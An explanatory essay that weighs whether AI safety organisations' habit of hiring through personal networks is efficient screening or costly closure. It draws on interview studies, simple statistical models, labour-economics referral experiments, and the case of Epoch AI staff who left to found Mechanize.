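# Network-based hiring in AI safety: efficient screening or costly closure

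## What the dispute is about and how AI safety organisations hire

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, above all catastrophe. Its organisations often hire people whom their staff, funders or collaborators already know. This practice is called network-based hiring, which means finding, assessing or choosing candidates through people the employer knows and trusts. Defenders think it is an efficient and sensible way to staff a young field that has few credentials of its own. Critics think it misses capable people, leads people in these organisations to think alike and weakens the field's standing with governments and mainstream science.

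Suppose a research group of eight people needs a research manager. The director can message someone she worked with two years ago, talk to him twice and hire him within the month. Or she can run an open round, a publicly advertised hiring process in which every applicant goes through the same written application, interviews, reference checks and perhaps a work test, where candidates do a sample of the job's tasks and the employer grades it. The open round takes weeks of staff time, and afterwards the director may still know less about the chosen candidate than she already knew about her old colleague.

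In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants to his new team, Dovetail, said that messaging someone he already knew was far easier than dealing with a stranger, to whom his reaction was "Well, now I have to vet you." A defender and a critic of the director's message can both be right about the same hire. The defender points to first-hand evidence that no application form could match, while the critic objects that nobody else had the chance to apply and asks who the director's old colleagues tend to be.

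### Sourcing, assessing, deciding

Employers use their networks in three ways, and much of the argument is confused because some people defend one use while others criticise another.

Sourcing is finding people to consider. In a recruiting guide for colleagues, a member of one AI safety organisation advises going through employees' contacts, asking well-connected people for names on a call (in an email they don't stop to think), and then asking each person found this way for the best person they know. The reason given is that the best candidates probably won't answer an advert. Assessing is estimating how good a candidate is. Here the network supplies evidence, either the employer's own memory of working with someone or a referral (an introduction or recommendation from someone the employer knows). Deciding is choosing whom to hire, and here knowing a candidate can break a tie or override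 the evidence.

An employer can do any of these without the others. It can collect names from friends and then give every candidate a blind-graded work test. It can also advertise publicly and then phone a friend about the finalists, which makes the process less open than it appears. So evidence that acquaintances are good at finding candidates doesn't show that personal connections should decide who gets hired.

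### Screening and closure

Screening means using imperfect signals to estimate qualities of a candidate that the employer cannot observe directly. AI safety employers want mission alignment (a real commitment to reducing risks from AI), discretion (reliability in handling confidential or dangerous information), and judgment (the ability to decide well without settled standards or quick feedback). A CV shows none of these. The employer gets a signal, which can be thought of as the true quality plus some error. For example, nervousness in an interview makes a good candidate look worse, while charm makes a weak one look better.

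In the standard textbook case, where candidates' quality and the error in the signal both follow a bell curve, an employer's best estimate of a candidate's quality lies between the average and what the signal shows. The weight on the signal is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, the estimate goes halfway from the average to the signal. If the error variance is half the quality variance, it goes two-thirds of the way. Even an employer with no prejudice will therefore give an excellent stranger with a noisy signal a lower estimate than an equally excellent acquaintance whose signal is less noisy.

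Closure occurs when a group, intentionally or not, restricts jobs or other opportunities to its own members. The idea goes back to Max Weber, who described in *Economy and Society* (1922) how a group of competitors uses a visible trait of its rivals, such as language, religion or descent, as a pretext for excluding them. The British sociologist Frank Parkin reworked the idea in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979). He distinguished exclusion, by which a group guards its advantages against those below, from usurpation, by which those below try to take a share of them. He counted educational credentials among the main modern tools of exclusion, so open competitions can exclude people as closed networks do, for example by requiring a doctorate. Weber and Parkin wrote mostly about groups pursuing their own advantage, but an AI safety employer can cause closure without wanting to exclude anyone.

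The director's choice shows how one practice can be both efficient screening and costly closure. She hires an acquaintance over a stranger of equal quality because she has better evidence about the acquaintance. This is hard to fault as screening, but it excludes the stranger, and he stays excluded because he never gets the job in which he could have shown how good he was.

Homophily, the tendency of people to know and recommend others who resemble them, narrows the pool further. Suppose half of the qualified people in a hypothetical field have background A, but 90% of the staff do, and each staff member recommends someone of their own background 80% of the time. Then 74% of referrals have background A (0.9 × 0.8 plus 0.1 × 0.2). If employers replace the whole staff in proportion to these referrals, the share falls to 64% in the next round, so the imbalance fades fairly fast. If staff recommend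 their own background 95% of the time instead, the two figures are 86% and 82%, and the imbalance hardly fades. Homophily alone delays the entry of people from other backgrounds, and the delay is longer when homophily is stronger or staff turnover is slower. Outsiders, meaning candidates with no personal tie to people already working in AI safety, do worse than this arithmetic suggests because nobody recommends them.

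### Efficient for whom?

When defenders call network-based hiring efficient, they usually mean efficient for the employer filling the vacancy. It may be more or less efficient for the field as a whole, because a hire can also help or harm other organisations.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that an employer needs 40 hours to vet a stranger and 10 to vet an acquaintance. If the two candidates are equally good, the employer saves 30 hours by hiring the acquaintance. But if it had vetted the stranger, three other organisations might later have relied on its reference and saved 30 hours each. The 30 extra hours of vetting would then have saved the field 90, yet no single employer had a reason to spend them. Similarly, when organisations fill vacancies from each other's staff, each director solves their own hiring problem without adding anyone to the field.

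The spillovers can also favour caution. If a poorly vetted hire leaks dangerous information, the employer bears only part of the harm. Bringing a poorly suited person into the field can do harm even if their first job suits them, since another organisation may later hire them for one that doesn't. So the gap between what is efficient for an employer and what is efficient for the field doesn't by itself show that there is too much network-based hiring. It does mean that an employer's satisfaction with its own hires isn't enough to establish whether the practice is efficient for the field.

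### A small field in a few places

The field is small enough for many of its people to know each other. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 at 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. These numbers are rough because the compiler found organisations partly with an AI search tool and estimated staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the analysis. The total also leaves out people who do safety work at organisations not labelled as AI safety organisations. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on safety at the AI companies alone might fit on a single transatlantic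 flight.

The 2025 count is probably out of date. LinkedIn reported that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91% in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. But LinkedIn's category is broader than the count's and includes people who build safeguards into ordinary products.

Much of the field is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where, as Transformer reported, colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Funding is also concentrated. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has criticised the field's insularity. Both the foundation and many of the field's early staff have ties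 to effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources, which took up AI risk when most academics considered it fringe.

The field's history helps explain why AI safety organisations hire through their networks. For close to a decade, the people who worried about these risks worked almost alone, and an employer who looked outside their circle would have found hardly anyone to hire. This reason is weaker now that applications to MATS, a training programme that connects early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

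### What employers report

In the last quarter of 2025 MATS Research, the organisation behind that programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side. Interviewees gave the most weight to direct experience of working with the candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. MATS Research attributes this to a shortage of senior people, since an organisation with nobody free to supervise a weak hire can't risk making one. Employers who hire this way are using their networks to assess candidates, which would affect even someone who applied through an advert. MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in one of the conclusions, that fellowships like its own matter as hiring pipelines because they let employers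 watch people at work.

A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* objected to this caution, complaining that fear of bad hires slows everything down and favours people the recruiter already knows. According to the same discussion, employers in regulated finance accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts.

In AI safety, generalists are people who run operations, build up organisations or manage research. The best evidence on how they are hired is a 2026 interview study, whose interviewers were themselves career changers seeking generalist roles. They approached about 20 organisations, heard back from twelve, and based their analysis on seven interviews and one written reply. One interview was a follow-up with an earlier participant, so the findings may come from only seven people. Most worked in governance or in field-building, which means recruiting,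 training and connecting people for the field.

Four respondents named a personal connection as the most common route to a hire, and all but one of the rest implied it. Employers might approach someone they knew, take a recommendation from a departing member of staff or hire an acquaintance from a conference. Open rounds had often brought in few applicants, or applicants who lacked context, meaning knowledge of the field's people, vocabulary and past debates. Elsewhere in the field, recruiters complain that such jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. Respondents also blamed AI writing tools, which have made applying so easy that employers can no longer treat a large number of applications as a sign of interest or a well-written one as a sign of clear thinking. That gives employers a new reason, unrelated to clannishness, to rely on people they know.

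The leader of one small research organisation said that finding generalists was not among its main problems, since a referral had met its latest need. The interviewers suspect that such referrals help to hide a shortage across the field. Other respondents described problems with hiring from within the network. People with research backgrounds ran operations teams whose output needed correction, and researchers became managers out of duty. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and reported that the newcomer learned enough context in weeks and did a great deal of good. This is one success, reported by the employer, and no respondent described an outside hire that failed.

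Respondents disagreed about what to look for in candidates. Some put mission alignment first, arguing that an employer can teach context but will struggle to repair a lack of commitment. Others put competence first, arguing that anyone who applies for an AI safety job at current salaries has already shown some commitment, and that screening heavily for more drives off strong candidates. The salary argument is weaker for AI companies, where one recent advert for a safety researcher offered $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, but few of these respondents were hiring for such jobs. Nobody has tested either view systematically in AI safety.

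The interviewers noticed that hiring managers may mistake low context for low mission alignment, which makes the disagreement worse. A committed newcomer who doesn't know the vocabulary sounds uncommitted, and someone fluent in it may only be feigning commitment. The interviewers confuse the two in their own write-up when they say that the mission-alignment-first camp expects trouble from hires who lack context, although they also describe that camp as happy to hire such people and teach them. People also disagree about how fast context can be learned. Several respondents thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks. One disagreed in the case of research managers, and a commenter on the published results suspected that people who say "weeks" have low standards.

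Whatever their other views, respondents largely agreed on assessing candidates for operations jobs mainly through work tests, even when they had found those candidates through acquaintances. Together with the MATS Research interviews, this suggests that employers use networks mostly to find candidates for operations jobs but rely on them a good deal to assess candidates for research jobs, though the samples are too small to establish this.

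The interviewers call their findings directional because they conducted too few interviews, covered too few technical organisations, had a stake in finding that the field is hard to enter, and favoured a new fellowship as the remedy from early on. Respondents disagreed about whether the pattern will correct itself as the field grows or whether networks will keep reproducing themselves.

### The missing count

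Nobody appears to have published a field-wide count of hires by channel, which would help more than another round of interviews. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* sorts three years of adverts by the skills employers asked for. The adverts come from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in EA, and jobs that directors fill by messaging someone may never be advertised. MATS commissioned a map of the whole field in the spring of 2026, but it covers headcount and spending, not hiring channels. Even headcount was hard to measure. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor who did the work explains that one funder held a high position at four organisations and that some groups spend only a fraction of their effort on AI.

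Employers' advice to applicants is at least consistent with the interviews. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a summary of what AI safety organisations want in a hire, advises people to publish their work and to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington. An outsider can publish from anywhere. But neither the advice nor the interviews can show what share of jobs goes to people the employer already knew. To measure that, organisations would have to record how each candidate first reached them, whose recommendation they relied on and who else they considered.

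## How hiring through acquaintances screens, and when it pays

The case for network-based hiring as efficient screening has three premises:

1. Acquaintances know things about a candidate that an application doesn't contain.
2. They pass on what they know honestly, including what speaks against the candidate.
3. The employer gains more from this knowledge, in better choices and saved time, than it loses by choosing from a smaller pool.

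All of these are plausible, but each can fail while the others hold. A friend who has never seen the candidate work may give an honest recommendation that is of no use. A former manager may know that a candidate is weak and recommend him anyway as a favour. An employer can have accurate, honest reports on five people while somebody better than all five never hears about the job.

A director who hires her own former colleague doesn't depend on anyone else's report, but she does have to be objective about someone she likes. Most of the evidence from labour economics is about referrals, usually by ordinary employees to the firm they work for. A referral gives the employer weaker information than first-hand knowledge, so a defender of the director can fairly say that her case is better than the average referral.

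### Why referred candidates might do better

Getting a job through contacts is common. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, cite estimates that Americans find 30–60% of their jobs through networks, and 45% of the employees in their Kolkata sample had helped a friend or relative get a job with their current employer. Economists have four main explanations for why firms hire this way.

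The simplest explanation for why referrals help employers screen candidates is that they provide better information. A friend knows whether the candidate finishes what he starts and whether he would like the job. If this explanation is right, referred workers should do better than strangers with the same CV, even in a job where they have no contact with the person who referred them.

James Montgomery's *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (1991) models a labor market in which employers can't tell able workers from less able ones until after hiring them. Workers in the model mostly know people of similar ability (homophily in ability). An employer can therefore expect a good employee's friend to be better than average, even if the employee has no opinion about the friend's work.

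Suppose, using made-up figures, that half of 100 newcomers are able, and that 40 of the 100 get jobs through able employees, whose contacts are able 80% of the time. Those 40 include 32 able people, compared with 20 in a random draw. Only 18 able people remain among the other 60, so the share of able people on the open market falls from 50% to 30%. Employers who advertise now see a weaker pool, and in Montgomery's model they offer lower wages to everyone in it. An AI safety employer who complains about the quality of open applications may be seeing a result of other employers' network-based hiring, but would still be right to prefer a referral given that pool.

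Referred workers might also do better because of what happens after they start. The person who referred them can train or monitor them, and the two may work well together. The new hire may also try harder to avoid embarrassing the person who vouched for them. These benefits should disappear when the referrer isn't around.

Referrers may also favour people they know, a suspicion also raised about scientists who judge their acquaintances' work. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) cite research showing that parents' wage growth dropped sharply just when their employer hired one of their children, as if the firm had hired the child as a favour and given the parent smaller raises in return. Beaman and Magruder cite a study of the colonial British army in Ghana that concluded referrals lowered the quality of recruits because referrers exploited the system.

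Each explanation suggests a different policy. If referrers have information about candidates, the employer should question them closely. If able people know other able people, the employer should pay more attention to who is referring than to what they say. Peer benefits are a reason to put the referrer and the new hire on the same team. Favouritism is a reason to keep the referrer out of the decision.

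### Five acquaintances or 200 applicants

Suppose a director can choose among five people she knows, or advertise and get 200 applicants. She knows much more about each of the five. Whether that makes up for having 195 fewer candidates depends on how good her information is about each group. A simple model gives a rough sense of the size of this tradeoff.

Measure quality in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. Let r be the correlation between the director's signal of a candidate's quality and the candidate's true quality, so that r = 0 means her signal is worthless and r = 1 means it is perfect. If quality and signal both follow a bell curve, a candidate who looks s standard deviations above average is on average r × s above average in fact. The director hires whoever looks best. Write E(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which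 is how good the best-looking of n candidates will look on average. Then

expected quality of the hire = r × E(n).

E(5) is 1.16 and E(200) is 2.75. The table's values of r are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured r for AI safety employers.

| Pool | r | Expected quality of the hire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 acquaintances | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 200 applicants | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 200 applicants | 0.25 | 0.69 |
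| 5 acquaintances who are on average 0.5 better than applicants | 0.7 | 1.31 |

An r of 0.7 is generous, since it puts the best estimate about halfway from the average to the signal. At 0.4 the best estimate moves only 16% of the way. The large pool still does better in the second row, because picking the best of 200 makes up for a lot of noise. The two options break even when the open round's r is about 0.30. The large pool does worse if r falls to 0.25, which could happen if AI-written applications all start to look alike.

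If the five acquaintances are better on average than the applicants, as Montgomery's model predicts when the director and her staff are able, the open round would need an r of about 0.48 to do as well, or well over 1,000 applicants if r stays at 0.4. A defender of network-based hiring should therefore care more about whether his acquaintances are better on average than about how well he knows them. Whether they are better is also harder to check, because he has seen his acquaintances at work but not the applicants.

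Extra candidates help a good deal in a small pool, but less and less as the pool grows. Going from 200 applicants to 400 improves the expected hire by about 8%, while raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 improves it by 25%. Ten acquaintances at r = 0.7 give 1.08, almost as good as the open round, so a director who dislikes advertising should at least ask for more names, though she will know the sixth to tenth people less well. An open round at r = 0.4 needs only about 30 applicants to match the five acquaintances, but some AI safety employers have reported getting very few applicants, and for them even that number is a real constraint.

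Open rounds also cost more. Let C be the extra cost of the open round and v the money value to the employer of one standard deviation of quality over the time the hire stays. Let m be the amount by which acquaintances are better on average. Hiring from the network pays when

C > v × [r(open) × E(n open) − r(known) × E(n known) − m].

The term in brackets is about 0.28 in the table's first two rows. Suppose one standard deviation is worth $40,000 a year and the open round takes 150 more hours of staff time at $75 an hour. The open round then costs about $11,000 extra and gains about $11,000 a year, so it pays for itself if the hire stays longer than a year. For a six-month contract, it would cost more than it gains, so the director should message her friend. If the term in brackets is negative, because the open round's signal is poor or the acquaintances are much better, hiring through the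 network is both cheaper and better.

Employers often say they fear a bad hire more than they want a brilliant one. On these numbers, that fear favours hiring through the network only where the open round's signal is poor. The chance of hiring someone more than a standard deviation below the average candidate is a little under 2% with the five acquaintances and just over 1% with 200 applicants at r = 0.4, because the best-looking of 200 applicants looks very good. With an open-round signal of r = 0.25, the chance of such a hire from the 200 applicants rises to about 4%.

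Expected quality also falls quickly when the director makes several hires from a few acquaintances. If she hires three of the same five, their expected qualities are 0.81, 0.35 and 0. The top three of 200 applicants at r = 0.4 have expected qualities of about 1.10, 0.96 and 0.89, and she needs only one application round to find them. An organisation making a single hire and one planning to double in size should therefore reach different answers about whether to hire through acquaintances, even if they have the same contacts and read applications equally well.

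She can also consider the five acquaintances together with the 200 applicants. If she discounts each group's signals by the right amount, the expected quality of her hire rises to about 1.19, the best result in the table's basic case, and she hires an acquaintance roughly a quarter of the time. However, this costs as much as the open round, and she has to resist the feeling that someone she knows less about must be worse.

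All this assumes that quality is a single number, that the director picks the candidate who looks best and that the candidate accepts. It also assumes that quality varies as much among acquaintances as among applicants, that the errors in her signals are independent and that nobody manipulates the signal. Real hiring departs from all of these assumptions. For example, strong candidates turn down jobs, which hurts an open round more if acquaintances are more likely to accept. And if the director's whole circle shares a mistaken view of good work, her errors about the five will be correlated, and the true r will be lower than she thinks.

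### Nine firms' personnel records

*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) provides the broadest evidence on how referrals affect employers. It uses personnel data from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred and non-referred applicants had similar measured skills, but the firms were more likely to make offers to referred applicants, who were also more likely to accept.

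Referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred workers in high technology produced more patents. Referred workers were also much less likely to quit and earned slightly more. In call centres and trucking, where Burks and colleagues could calculate profits for each worker, referred workers were substantially more profitable. The extra profit came mainly from their staying longer and costing less to recruit, with little from better work.

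Pallais and Sands explain how referrals can help employers predict performance even when referred and other hires are similarly productive. Suppose a firm hires anyone it expects to score at least 70 out of 100 in the job, and has correctly learned that a referral adds 10 points to what a CV predicts. It will hire a referred applicant whose CV alone predicts 60, but a stranger only if their CV predicts at least 70. At the margin, both hires score 70, so an economist who compares them finds no difference and may conclude that the referral was worthless, even though the firm used it to decide whom to hire.

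Referred hires can turn out better than other hires, worse or the same, depending on how firms use the information. Earlier studies found that they were better among call-centre workers, worse among bank tellers and mostly the same in the nine firms. But this argument doesn't establish that hiring through referrals is efficient, because favouritism can produce the same pattern. A manager who does favours for his staff will also make more offers to referred applicants. Distinguishing information from favouritism requires observing applicants whom an ordinary employer would have rejected.

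### Three field experiments

In the first half of 2013, Pallais and Sands studied referrals by hiring workers in the Philippines through oDesk, an online freelance marketplace that later became Upwork. They first hired experienced workers and asked each to refer up to three others, without paying for the referrals. They then invited the referred workers and a random sample of other workers to apply, and hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less. Of the referred workers, 68% applied, compared with 6% of the others. At those rates, an employer would have to invite about 17 unreferred workers to get one application, but only one or two referred workers.

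One job was to answer questions about an airline's website every other day for 12 days. For some referred workers, the experimenters sent the referrer updates on the worker's performance and hinted that the referrer's own promotion depended on it. They told the other referred workers that their referrer would never see the results. The monitoring made no detectable difference to performance, and even the unmonitored referred workers did better than workers who had not been referred.

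Four months later the same workers got an offer from what looked like a different firm, for a job checking Twitter feeds. This time the experimenters didn't contact the referrers. The offer was accepted by 173 referred and 92 non-referred workers, and the referred workers again did better. They were about 11 percentage points more likely to submit their work and do so on time, and 20 points more likely to continue with the job, according to *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Little or none of this advantage was visible in their CVs.

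The referrers didn't work at the second firm, so peer benefits can't explain the result there, and neither can favouritism. The remaining explanations, better information and homophily in ability (people tending to know others about as able as themselves), are harder to separate. Referrals were most informative when the referrer was a high performer with a strong tie to the person referred. The effect of tie strength suggests that the referrer's knowledge of the person mattered, though close friends may also just be more alike.

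In another experiment, pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public service announcement, and each partner had a different requirement for it. Referred workers did substantially better with their own referrer than with someone else's. So peer benefits do exist, and they seem to come from working well together rather than from fear of letting the referrer down.

The oDesk referrers were honest enough to be useful without being paid, but Beaman and Magruder's findings in Kolkata were less reassuring. Between February and June 2009, they recruited 561 men door to door to solve puzzles by arranging coloured swatches into patterns according to logical rules. Each man was paid 135 rupees, more than this population's median daily income. They then asked each recruit to return with a male friend or relative who would be good at the same task, and randomly assigned the recruit one of five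 contracts for the referral. Three paid a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. The other two paid 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on the referral's performance.

The researchers also had to make sure that the bonus affected only the choice of whom to bring. So when a man came back with his referral, and before the referral started on the puzzles, they told both that the referrer would get the full bonus whatever happened. Any difference in results between the contracts then had to come from whom the men had picked.

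Their model shows why a bonus might be needed. A man chooses between two friends, one who seems good at the task and one he would personally rather help. His impression of a friend's ability is correct with probability β, between 0.5 (a coin toss) and 1. If the extra personal benefit of helping the second friend is d, he brings the better one only if the bonus P satisfies

P > d / (2β − 1).

Suppose d is worth 20 rupees. A man whose impressions are right 75% of the time will bring the better friend for any bonus above 40 rupees. If his impressions are right only 60% of the time, the bonus must be above 100, because he is less sure that passing over his cousin will earn it. At 50%, no bonus is enough. Raising the fixed fee doesn't change his choice, since he gets it either way.

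About 72% of the men came back with someone. The 50-rupee bonus made them nearly 8 percentage points more likely to bring a co-worker and about 7 points less likely to bring a relative. Both shifts are large, since only 12–15% of men on the fixed fees brought either. On average, though, the people they brought did no better at the puzzles. Only men who had done well on the puzzles brought better people for the bonus. For each standard deviation by which the referrer had scored higher, his referral scored about 0.37 standard deviations higher than under a fixed fee. Controlling for the referral's age, education, occupation, income and scores on two cognitive tests didn't shrink the effect, so these men had noticed something that a CV and a quick test would have missed.

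The men who had done badly also seem to have tried to refer good workers, since they too switched from relatives to co-workers, but they failed. When Beaman and Magruder asked the men how many puzzles their referral would solve, only the strong performers' guesses predicted the results. Referrals made without a performance bonus scored slightly below the men the researchers had found by knocking on doors, so an employer would have done about as well hiring a stranger.

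Other experiments also suggest that referrers don't simply name the best person they know. In *Job Referrals and Strategic Network Formation*, Witte (2018) found that people in Addis Ababa gave referrals partly in return for past or expected favours, and that this lowered productivity. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder report that men in Malawi referred few women, although they could name qualified women when the employer asked for them.

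The largest of the field experiments, reported in *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019), measured how a referral programme affects an employer as a whole. It randomly divided the 238 stores of an eastern European grocery chain with more than 10,000 workers into five groups for 13 months. One group had no referral programme, and one encouraged staff to refer people but paid nothing. The other three paid bonuses of different sizes, up to 40% of a month's after-tax salary, if the employee and the person they referred both stayed at least five months.

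Staff made no referrals when they were encouraged but not paid to, and even with the largest bonus, only 5% of hires came from referrals. They said they didn't think the jobs were good enough to recommend to friends. Referred hires were 45% less likely to leave than similar non-referred hires. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals but reduced this advantage, presumably because staff became less selective.

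Turnover in stores with a referral programme fell by about 15% overall, and it fell even in stores where nobody made a referral. Friebel and colleagues attribute about 95% of the savings to non-referred workers staying longer. Their surveys suggest that staff felt respected because the firm had asked for their help with hiring. If that is right, most of the benefit had little to do with hiring acquaintances. A director might get that benefit by running an open round with staff on the hiring panel, but not by hiring an old colleague without involving staff.

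### From cashiers to research groups

The finding most likely to carry over to an AI safety organisation with eight employees is that people who are good at a job can recognise, or at least tend to know, others who are good at it. It appeared both on oDesk and in Kolkata, two very different settings. A strong researcher's endorsement of another researcher is therefore real evidence. His endorsement of an operations manager is weaker evidence, because he may resemble the men who did badly at the puzzles and couldn't tell who would do well. This is a reason for AI safety employers to give operations candidates a work test even when they find them through friends, as some do.

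There is less evidence on the qualities these employers most want to know about. The oDesk jobs tested diligence at routine tasks, and the Kolkata puzzles had right answers that a supervisor could check within minutes. Neither shows whether a referrer can spot good judgment on a research question that may take years to settle. The extra patents are the closest evidence, but they are a single result from a non-randomised comparison in one industry.

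Lower turnover is the most consistent benefit in these studies, but it may be worth less to AI safety than to a trucking firm. Call centres and grocery stores constantly replace people, so they quickly save money when a hire stays. A small research group hires rarely and may suffer badly when a researcher leaves, but if she moves to another AI safety organisation, the field loses much less than her employer does.

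The Kolkata inequality also helps explain when referrers will be honest. AI safety organisations mostly don't need to pay referral bonuses, because reputation can give referrers the same incentive. In a small field, a referrer will meet the people he advised again and may lose their trust after a bad recommendation, which raises P. But where colleagues are also friends and housemates, the personal benefit of helping someone is larger too, which raises d. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. It probably depends on how quickly a bad hire becomes obvious, since a referrer has little to fear if nobody finds out for three years that he was wrong.

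A referral also adds less when the employer can see other evidence of a candidate's ability. Pallais and Sands describe research on oDesk agencies, groups of workers who share a brand. Belonging to an agency helped inexperienced workers get hired, but mattered less once they had feedback scores from previous employers. If AI safety works the same way, a trusted colleague's word should matter more for junior candidates than for a senior researcher with ten years of published papers. The hiring managers who told MATS Research that they weigh endorsements ahead of publications didn't distinguish between junior and senior candidates, and they may be giving endorsements too much weight for senior hires.

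The studies also differ in how much screening came after the referral. At the grocery chain, 97% of referred applicants got the job, which is reasonable for a cashier's post that almost anyone can fill. Technology firms' work is closer to research, and Friebel and colleagues note that large American ones often promise their staff only that referred applicants will get serious consideration. A director who hires a research manager after two conversations with an old colleague is screening as lightly as the grocery chain did, but for a job more like those at the technology firms. The evidence on referrals doesn't justify this, though her first-hand knowledge may.

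## What a trusted network can tell about mission alignment, discretion and judgment

The referral experiments didn't test whether people who know a candidate can tell an employer about her mission alignment, discretion or judgment. An acquaintance can know a lot about one of these qualities and nothing about the others. A former housemate may know that a candidate gives away a fifth of her salary but not how she handles confidential documents.

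### Commitment and vocabulary

Mission alignment matters because a manager sees few of the choices that determine whether research is useful. A researcher chooses which result to follow up, whether to drop a project that would make a good paper but no longer seems to reduce any risk, and how much to help an AI company that asks for advice. If she shares her manager's goals, he can leave these choices to her.

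Interviews are a poor test of commitment because every candidate knows the right answer to "Why do you want to work here?" An acquaintance may have seen the candidate make a sacrifice for the work, such as turning down a better-paid job or spending a year on the problem without pay. But the candidate was choosing only between the options available then, and someone who chose AI safety over a university post may not choose it over an AI company's salary. In a social circle where nearly everyone worries about AI, it is also easy to say that one worries too, so a friend who mostly meets the candidate at parties knows little more about their commitment than an interviewer would.

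It is easy to mistake fluency in the group's vocabulary for commitment, and the interviewers who studied generalist hiring did so in their own write-up. A recruiter who thought the field hired too much from its own circles needed candidates to understand that AI might cause a catastrophe and might develop fast, but didn't need them to know the phrase "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it). An interviewer can avoid relying on jargon by describing an idea in ordinary English and asking the candidate what she would do about it.

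In 2022 effective altruists argued publicly about whether their movement relied too much on personal connections. Defenders said connections let people make decisions quickly and cheaply. One feared that a movement that stops selecting for shared values drifts back towards what everyone else thinks. He or she added that fellow members bring useful ways of thinking as well as concern for the mission.

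Shared values can also reduce the need for supervision. A director who spends one hour a week checking a new colleague's choices instead of four saves about 150 hours a year, as much as the extra staff time assumed earlier for an open round. This helps only if she is right about the colleague, and a committed person can still be bad at the job.

The critic who started the argument agreed that employers should look for commitment, but thought they were using shared friends as a stand-in for it and wrongly assuming that only members of the movement could believe in an organisation's mission. The critic had joined an existential-risk charity while sharing the movement's values but not belonging to it. The critic also guessed that about half of members' apparent similarity in useful ways of thinking was jargon and manner of speaking.

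Demonstrated concern is usually better evidence of commitment than a shared friend, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose half of all candidates are committed. If 80% of the committed candidates and 40% of the others share a friend with the employer, learning of a shared friend raises the chance that a candidate is committed from 50% to 67%. If 30% of the committed candidates and only 3% of the others have spent a year working on the problem without pay, learning of that year raises the chance to 91%. The chance falls to 25% for a candidate without a shared friend, but only to 42% for one without an unpaid year, since most committed candidates haven't done one either.

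An employer often learns about the unpaid year from a shared friend, and so can get both kinds of evidence at once. The critic argues that the employer should ask the friend what the candidate has done, and give a stranger who has done the same thing the same credit.

### Three people leave Epoch AI

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data intended to let AI do all paid human work. All three came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks and forecasts AI development and that drew much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described Epoch as an AI governance institution that Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. Many people who wanted AI to slow down saw it as a case of safety funding building the skills and reputations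 of people who were now trying to speed AI up. Some concluded that such organisations should hire more carefully, because staff who leave take with them the knowledge and standing they gained there.

This would be a clear failure to screen for mission alignment if the founders had hidden their views, but Barnett plainly hadn't. In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written while he worked at Epoch, he argued that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good and might require a global police state to maintain. He found the existing arguments for catastrophe abstract and detached from evidence about real AI systems, though he accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe.

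Barnett went further in a later post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, writing that accelerating AI was "plausibly a lot better" than delaying it "on current margins", largely because of what AI could do for people already alive. He expected that even AIs with goals unlike ours would mostly work within existing laws and trade with people. But he said he probably wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the risk of human extinction in return for a cure for ageing. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he opened in 2020, dates the post to 25 April 2024, a year before the launch of Mechanize.

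Barnett was still making the case in January 2026. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he argued that nobody can reliably predict a policy's effects over billions of years, so such effects can't justify large, concrete harms to people alive today. He held these views well before the business existed, which makes it less likely that he invented them to excuse it.

Erdil's earlier statements are less conclusive. He took part in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, which included a discussion of why "utopia vs. doom" is a poor way to think about advanced AI, but someone can believe that without wanting to automate every job. Barnett's openness also doesn't establish what Besiroglu, who helped lead Epoch from the start, had told its funders.

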